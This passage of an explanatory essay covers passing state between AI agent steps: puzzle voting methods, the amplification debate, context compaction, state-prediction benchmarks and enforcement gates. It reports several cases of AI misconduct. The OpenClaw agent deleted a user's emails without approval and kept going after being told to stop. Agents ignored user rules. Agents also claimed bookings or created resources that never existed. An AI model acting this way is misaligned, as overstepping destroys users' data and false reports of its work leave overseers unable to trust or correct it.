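2. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from the current board. It also predicts eight moves from the board before it.
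3. LEAD discards a prediction from the earlier board if it contradicts the move already accepted, and asks for another.
4. Each remaining prediction gives one vote for the current step. The voting continues until one answer leads by three.

The following table gives o4-mini's success rates, each over 50 attempts. "Without lookahead" means that predictions stop at the current step.

| Method | *n* = 11 | *n* = 12 | *n* = 13 |
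|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated steps | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated steps with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD without predictions from the earlier board | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| LEAD without lookahead | 100% | 32% | 28% |
| Complete LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Looking ahead, combined with votes from the earlier board, raised the success rate at *n* = 13 from 28% to 76%. Without those votes, LEAD never succeeded at that size.

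GPT-5.2's results on a puzzle with *n* = 15 suggest why the earlier board helps so much. On step 63, the hardest, the model was right 50% of the time when it started from that step's own board, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

The predictions that started one step earlier also got their first move, step 62, right 74% of the time. This suggests that the other 26% had already gone wrong at that step, in which case LEAD would discard them. If the remaining predictions are always right about step 63, each round of voting includes at least one correct vote. A wrong answer can then tie with the right one in a round but cannot get ahead of it.

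With o4-mini at *n* = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for isolated steps with voting. LEAD also can't correct a mistake that all the first-stage answers share. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at *n* = 17 that the researchers raised the number of first-stage answers from 17 to 70.

With Qwen3 at *n* = 14, LEAD succeeded 84% of the time and isolated steps with voting succeeded 100%, although Pushkin and Abbé write that LEAD consistently outperforms voting on isolated steps. Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the size of the puzzle. GPT-5.2 with isolated steps and voting solved 20% of puzzles at *n* = 13 and all of them at *n* = 14. Different models failed on different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some errors.

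### Can enough state be passed on?

The state of either puzzle fits in a few dozen symbols. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which relies on many short-lived workers, and critics doubted that such workers could pass on everything needed for serious intellectual work. In 2018, MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky with Christiano's replies.

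Yudkowsky imagined agents that know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working at the end of that day. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus. They might follow written rules for a computation that produced the invention, but none of them would understand it. Their good intentions then wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the result served a good or bad purpose.

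Christiano replied that people with only a short time to think would still eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky's objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* was about understanding, but another participant in the online discussion of it raised the problem of passing state from one agent to the next. Some methods keep everything they need in a compact form. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, stores its progress in one table that an agent can update and hand to the next. Scientific research may not work this way. A scientist with one week might spend all of it learning what earlier scientists had found, and then have to hand over to someone with the same problem.

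A reply, apparently by Christiano, proposed dividing the state among many agents so that none of them needs to hold all of it. For example, if a theory consists of two constraints, a different person could be responsible for each. The writer acknowledged that whether this would work was an open question, and asked for examples of knowledge that couldn't be divided. He expected that people could divide anything they could write down formally.

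Two years later, a reader asked whether anyone had produced the demonstrations that a supporter of the approach had hoped for. The supporter answered that progress on easier questions was reasonable but much slower than expected.

MAKER doesn't settle this dispute. Its state is as compact as the simplex algorithm's table, and people supplied the strategy. Its calls resemble Yudkowsky's agents following written rules, since a call can produce the right move without understanding why the strategy works. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether models can carry out a plan. They have also begun to let models divide tasks themselves and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

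Workers in different branches of a divided task may also need each other's results. The reply in the online discussion suggests that a worker could repeat the whole other branch as part of its own work. This is safe for pure reasoning, but if the branch sends emails, an agent would have to repeat it in a replica.

### What carries over to a repository

The Towers of Hanoi has three properties that make isolated steps work, and a software repository has each of them only in part:

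| Property | Towers of Hanoi | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description of the state | Positions of the disks and the previous move | A commit describes its own files, but not installed packages, databases or remote services |
| Known strategy | Yes | For some routine changes, such as renaming a function everywhere |
| Rule for what is legal | Yes | Compilers and tests reject some wrong changes and accept others |

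The complete state can be too large to pass at every step. Assuming about ten tokens per line of code, the typical SWE-Maintain project comes to roughly 17,000 tokens, which a program could include in every call, but the repositories in SWE-Milestone would need between 480,000 and 4.8 million tokens per call, before any voting. Irrelevant material can also make a model less reliable, which is why MAKER gives each call only the information it needs. That information is easy to identify in the puzzle, but identifying it in a repository requires knowing the step's read set.

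Without a known strategy, votes are also harder to count. Ten correct fixes for a bug may all use different code, so none would get a second vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to recognise equivalent answers, but the result would depend on that model's judgement.

Even the puzzle requires a strategy as well as a rule for which moves are legal. Moving a disk back to where it came from is legal but makes no progress. Similarly, a compiler would accept the client in the timeout example, even though it multiplies a value already in milliseconds by 1,000.

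Voting wouldn't have caught that error either. Ten copies of agent B, all working from the old repository, would probably have made the same mistake because they would all have lacked the same information about agent A's task.

Giving B the complete state would have helped only if B had started after A finished. Passing on the complete state therefore forces agents to take turns. MAKER can collect the votes for one move in parallel, but it has to settle each move before starting the next.

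Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps could also make AI safer, because each call receives little information and has little influence, and collusion between independent calls would be harder. In their puzzle, a call can only return a move and a board, but an agent with a short description and access to a command line could delete a whole project. The experiment also didn't include any calls in which the model tried to cause harm.

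Repositories have an advantage over the puzzles because their files exist independently of what an agent writes about them. If an agent describes a file wrongly, a later agent can open the file and correct the mistake. In both puzzle experiments, the board existed only in the text that one call passed to the next, so the correct board was lost as soon as a call wrote a wrong one. An agent working in a repository can also change one line without copying the rest of the project, though one that rewrites a long file from beginning to end could leave out a line, just as o4-mini left out a checker.

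## Summaries of a state too large to pass on

A program can include a whole puzzle board in every prompt, but not a large repository or a full mailbox. The next step then has to work from a state summary, a text or structured record that stands in for the environment state. Suppose an agent leaves this note for the next one:

```
Tasks 1 to 3 are finished.
All tests pass.
Don't edit the payment module.
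```

A summary that one agent leaves for the next can fail in three ways. It may omit a change, such as a renamed database. Its claim that the tests pass may be false because the agent edited a file after last running them. Or the next agent may read a warning not to edit the payment module and edit it anyway. These failures have different remedies, so it helps to check separately whether the summary is complete, whether it is true, and whether the next agent acts on it.

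### Ten-minute turns

In 2018, Ought tested how well people can continue a stranger's work. In its Relay experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns at problems from Project Euler, a collection of maths puzzles that usually require a short program. Each participant received a code editor and a shared document with everything earlier participants had left, and passed both on. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours, and solved 4.

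Ought gave several reasons not to blame the division of the work for this apparently poor result. Skill varied so much that some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone. Participants also tended to need several turns to learn that the group did better when each person made a small contribution and prepared the next person's turn, instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Many problems also received little time. The average was seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns.

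Ought's remaining difficulty was that strangers couldn't be sure the code they received was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and one wrong line was still there at the end. The program had to track which digits a number contained, and this line left out the first digit. The code had become long, so such an error was hard to find in ten minutes. Clear notes wouldn't have helped much, since they would have described a program that gave wrong answers.

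A few habits seemed useful to Ought. Some participants spent part of their turn simplifying the notes, which left the next person more time to work. Others wrote tests for subproblems so that their successors could check code without having to trust its author. Participants also kept task lists that separated good next steps from tasks that somebody still had to make more concrete. A well-described next step is close to a context-free subtask. Ought didn't compare groups with and without these habits, and didn't think it had learned anything substantial yet about which strategies were most promising.

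### Progress files and task lists

A coding agent starting a new session is in much the same position as a Relay participant. Some agents therefore keep a progress file describing the work so far, or a task list with the status of each item. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes two such designs. Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, keeps a task ledger that it repeatedly rewrites in prose. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the state of the work at checkpoints. In both, a model still has to read a statement such as "step 3 completed" and draw the right conclusion from it.

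Unlike a Relay participant, an agent usually has time to compare the record with the repository. But even a complete record can't make up for faulty code. In the ChainSWE benchmark, keeping the whole conversation from earlier bugs barely helped agents, and a summary probably wouldn't have helped more. The main problem, as in Relay's longest chain, was that the inherited code was wrong.

### What a complete summary has to contain

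Whether a summary is complete depends on what comes next. Let *m*(*s*) be the summary of a state *s*. It is complete for the next step if two states with the same summary never require different actions:

if *m*(*s*₁) = *m*(*s*₂), then any action that is right in *s*₁ is also right in *s*₂

In the timeout example, the summary "the loader returns the timeout from the settings" is true both before and after agent A changes the unit from seconds to milliseconds. But the download client needs different code in each case, so the summary is incomplete for agent B unless it includes the unit. The summary without the unit is enough for an agent that only has to change the colour of a button.

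Whoever writes a summary therefore has to predict what later steps will read. This is hard even for someone who understands the project, because the later steps may not exist yet.

### Context compaction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, an agent program often replaces older messages with a summary and continues. This process, called context compaction, can remove the user's instructions along with old command output. An instruction given at the start may be one sentence among thousands of lines, and recent messages may not mention it.

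In 56 of the 290 reports of filesystem misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent didn't follow an instruction. They attributed 38 cases to the agent ignoring the instruction and 28 to compaction, with some cases in both groups. One agent that had ignored its rules explained that it focused on the problem and skipped checking them. A more obedient model might correct this. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't correct the failures caused by compaction, because the model no longer receives the instruction. The agent program could prevent these failures by storing the user's instructions separately and adding them word for word to every prompt.

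The division between the two causes is probably less certain than it looks from the counts, because a user who reports a broken rule sees what the agent did but may not know what text the model had received.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described a loss of this kind in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the date as 23 February.

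Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces Yue's account. She asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. It began deleting emails without approval. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and ended its processes.

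The number of emails she lost is unclear. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deletions. The agent's own message mentioned hundreds of emails it had binned or archived.

The cause is also uncertain. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered having to wait for her approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer doesn't rule out her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have answered without any record of the original. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something. Compaction of the first instruction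 also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because those messages were new.

Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into a file called `MEMORY.md` that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. If OpenClaw loads this file into every session, the rule can survive compaction, but the agent could still disregard it. Giving the agent permission to read messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions regardless of what it remembered.

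### Memory systems and full histories

Some agent programs use a memory system, which stores selected information from a session and retrieves it when it seems relevant. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems with simply keeping the full history. Agents did 224 tasks in 30 text adventures with up to 20 rooms each, then answered questions about what they had encountered, such as where an object was or which key opened a door.

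The researchers tested each memory system with three models. In all nine combinations, the agent completed fewer tasks than the same model with its full history, by 7 to 22 percentage points. Scores on the questions changed less, ranging from 6 points lower to 2 points higher. The researchers suggest that the memory systems may lose fine-grained evidence. The comparison doesn't cover sessions too long for the model to read in full, where some selection is unavoidable.

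The question score may overstate what an agent knows about the world when the agent explores little. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer was that it couldn't know, and an agent that has seen less can give this answer more often. Among the agents with full histories, Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks, 34%, but had the highest question score, 59%.

### A right reply with a wrong state

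A summary can cover everything the next step needs and still be false. After running a command, an agent often sees only a short reply, such as "Equipment returned", and has to infer what else changed. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well models make such inferences. Their benchmark consists of 400 single tool calls from 167 simulated environments. For each call, the model receives the complete pre-state, the call itself and the tool's source code, and predicts two things:

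- the reply that the tool will return
- a list of changes to the state.

A program applies the predicted changes to the pre-state and compares the result with the post-state that the tool produced. The prediction counts as correct only if the whole state matches.

When a call changed nothing, every model predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. The other 300 calls were much harder:

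| Model | Reply correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% |

The last two models predicted the state correctly more often than the reply because they tended to return a bare message, such as "Security not found", where the tool returned the same message inside a structured record. With reasoning on, Claude's score for replies rose to 60.7%, but its score for states was still only 19.7%. Reasoning made little difference to the other models' state scores, except that DeepSeek's rose to 19%.

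Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew. Models got the state right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change, but in no more than 4% with five. Some calls with seven or more changes were easier because all the changes followed one pattern. For instance, all six models whose answers Liu and colleagues examined could predict the result of a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

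Part of the difficulty was unavoidable. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with at least three changes involved a value that didn't exist until the tool ran, such as the current time. In one of these calls, a login system checked a one-time code and updated five fields. Six of the seven models predicted the correct reply, but none got the whole state right. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields, but its guess for the time was 34 seconds off.

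Other errors were avoidable. When a tool created an additional record, such as a log entry for returned equipment, the models' wrong predictions of the state omitted that record in 68% to 79% of cases. Models also applied rules that were not in the code. One tool accepted three new wildlife observations, but four models predicted that it would reject them, and three of the four treated valid latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid.

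Anyone who looks only at the reply can easily miss these errors. When a call made three changes and GLM-5 got the state wrong, its predicted reply was still correct 86% of the time. A checker would likewise find that the reply matched an agent's message while the agent's summary of the state was wrong.

The benchmark is stricter than many uses of a summary, since four correct fields out of five count as a failure even though the fifth may not matter. An agent in a real environment can also inspect the state after the call, but the models in this test couldn't. The low scores are therefore a reason to base summaries on that state, for example by computing a diff, rather than on what the reply seems to imply.

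### Inferring the state from a transcript

Reading the actual state requires access to it, and test environments with real databases are expensive to build. AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps for testing agents, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, propose doing without the database. Their system, developed at PayPal, tests agents for shopping and account services with several language models in different roles:

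1. Someone writes a scenario with a customer's goal, the facts at the start, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent.
2. One model plays the customer, and others play the tools that the agent calls.
3. After each tool call, a state tracker reads the whole conversation so far and writes down the current state, such as the balance of an account.
4. At the end, another model compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

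The tracker produces each summary from the full transcript instead of updating the previous one. Chuang and colleagues chose this method so that errors wouldn't accumulate the way they did in the isolated steps of the Checkers Jumping puzzle.

Three people judged 50 of the tracker's states, and the majority considered 92% of them correct. At that accuracy, if each step relied on the previous summary and errors were independent and permanent, the state would have a 43% chance of being correct after ten steps.

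The tracker has an easier job than the models in EnvSimBench, where the best one got 23% of changed states right, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The tracker reads the tool's reply, which often contains the new values. People judged whether its summary was right, while EnvSimBench required an exact match with a program's output. The simulated tools also read from the inferred state, so there was no separate database that could differ from it. On a real platform, an automatic rule might change a record without any message in the transcript, and the tracker could not detect the change.

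The final verdicts were less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports over 90% agreement between people and the judging model, but two experts and the model all agreed in only 82.7% of conversations on whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. Some of that disagreement may have been between the experts. The best agent scored 85.8% with the original judge and 75.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both judges ranked the five agents in the same order. The method may therefore be adequate for comparing agents over many conversations, but an overseer who has to accept or reject one step depends on a single verdict.

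### Showing, directing and enforcing

Even a complete and accurate summary has no effect if the next step ignores it. Zhang and colleagues studied this by keeping the task and model the same and changing only how the state reached the agent. In each test, an agent handled a purchasing project, with steps such as asking suppliers for offers and choosing one. The user requested the steps out of order over 44 turns and changed the plan midway. Each step could be pending, blocked by an unfinished step, done, or cancelled.

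Some turns were traps. The user might mention a finished step again without asking the agent to redo it, or request a step too early. An agent succeeded only if it made no mistake in the whole project, which meant doing every permitted step once and repeating a step only on explicit orders. The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Transcript.** The agent sees only the plan and the conversation.
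- **Checklist.** It also sees the exact status of every step at each turn.
- **Directives.** A separate program works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
- **Enforcement.** The agent gets the same directives, and the program also refuses any action that the status of the step forbids.

The table gives the share of ten-step projects without a mistake, from 128 projects per condition:

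| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Although the checklist was always correct, Qwen3-235B without reasoning still failed in 45% of the projects that used it. In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained, but didn't ask for a new one. The agent noted that the checklist listed the step as done, then booked it again. A directive stating that the step was complete prevented this mistake.

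Directives work only if the agent follows them, whereas enforcement doesn't require the agent's cooperation. In larger projects with traps, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of directives, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%. With the same gate enforced, a program that simply tried to book whatever the user mentioned would have succeeded in 99% of projects, so the high scores under enforcement are due more to the gate than to the agent.

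The advantage of enforcement over directives may also be smaller than it looks. The main scoring counted a booking whenever the agent wrote a valid booking code, even while refusing to book. When the researchers stopped counting these refusals as bookings, the remaining difference for Qwen3-235B could have been due to chance.

With reasoning before each reply, results in the four conditions were much closer together. For ten-step projects, no difference between neighbouring rows of the table was large enough to rule out chance. In denser 15-step projects, a gap remained between the transcript (63%) and the checklist (88%). Supplying one missing fact can also help a capable model a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed all 32 projects correctly when the instructions stated that each step should happen only once, compared with 16 of the same 32 without that sentence.

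### A ledger that the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own ledger. Without reasoning, the agent wrote a line whenever the status of a step changed, and a program showed it all the lines, unchecked, at every turn. The agent completed 70% of the ten-step projects and 79% of the 15-step ones, compared with 55% and 59% with the accurate checklist.

The researchers suggest that writing down a status affects a model's behaviour more than reading one. If so, an overseer might get better results by asking an agent to restate the relevant facts before it acts. With the ledger, the agent still repeated between 21 and 27 steps per 128 projects. It did better with directives, although for the larger projects this difference could be chance.

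The agent did far worse when retrieved passages replaced most of the conversation. When it received the plan, a few of these passages and only the last two exchanges, it completed at most 2% of projects. It failed mostly by skipping required steps.

### Where enforcement fails

A gate can only be as accurate as its record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the record at random, the success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with about 6.5. A false "done" entry always made the project fail, because the gate then blocked a step that the project still needed.

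The gate also has to recognise which step the user means. In the main tests, the requests used fixed wordings, and the gate identified the step almost perfectly. When another model reworded the requests, the gate was still right about 97.6% of the time, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn project. But success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives, while the transcript and checklist conditions hardly changed. An agent that obeys an "already done" directive for the wrong step will skip work it should have done.

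Results on two other benchmarks suggest when enforcement is worth its risks. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the rules concern facts in the database, such as whether a ticket is refundable. A gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate there from 39% to 54%. It did not change the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted actions that broke the rules.

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do something when a certain event occurs. The agent has to recognise the event in ordinary text, so it can't tell from a list of finished and unfinished steps whether it is time to act. Qwen3-235B did best when it was only shown the record, scoring 77% compared with 70% to 72% with the gates. It also did better with the displayed record than with its own ledger, the opposite of the result in the purchasing projects.

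For Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that enforced its own current judgement scored 55%, compared with 63% for the transcript with no record and 72% for the displayed record. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct.

### Receipts and claims

The record behind the directives and the gate marks a step as "done" only when the agent submits a booking with the step's code and the number of the current request. The number shows that the booking is new and not a copy of an earlier one. A statement such as "I've ordered the parts" does not change the record.

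The difference matters because agents can report work they haven't done. In one set of tests with Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 bookings, and in 70 of these cases the agent's message read as if it had made the booking. A record based on the messages would have included those 70 nonexistent bookings. When the agent received the refusal in the same turn, none of its messages about 89 refused bookings made this mistake.

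Similarly, the agent in the Agent-Diff benchmark that reported creating a shared hub would have had no identifier for a new hub to submit. Its record would have stayed open, showing the next agent that the hub was still missing. If the agent's claim had been enough to close the record, the next agent might have tried to add files to a hub that didn't exist.

A receipt is useful only if the agent can't produce it without doing the work. In the purchasing projects, writing the booking line was the work, so this problem didn't arise. An agent that pays a real invoice could invent a plausible reference number, so the number would have to come directly from the payment service or be looked up there. In a further test with tools, Zhang and colleagues had each tool write the request's number into a separate workspace, where a program could find it.

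Even a genuine receipt shows only that an action ran. In the earlier example of ten files moved to a missing folder, every command would have produced a receipt. The move should therefore be recorded only if the folder exists and contains all ten files. Some facts also go out of date, so a receipt for "all tests pass" should include the hash of the version that was tested.
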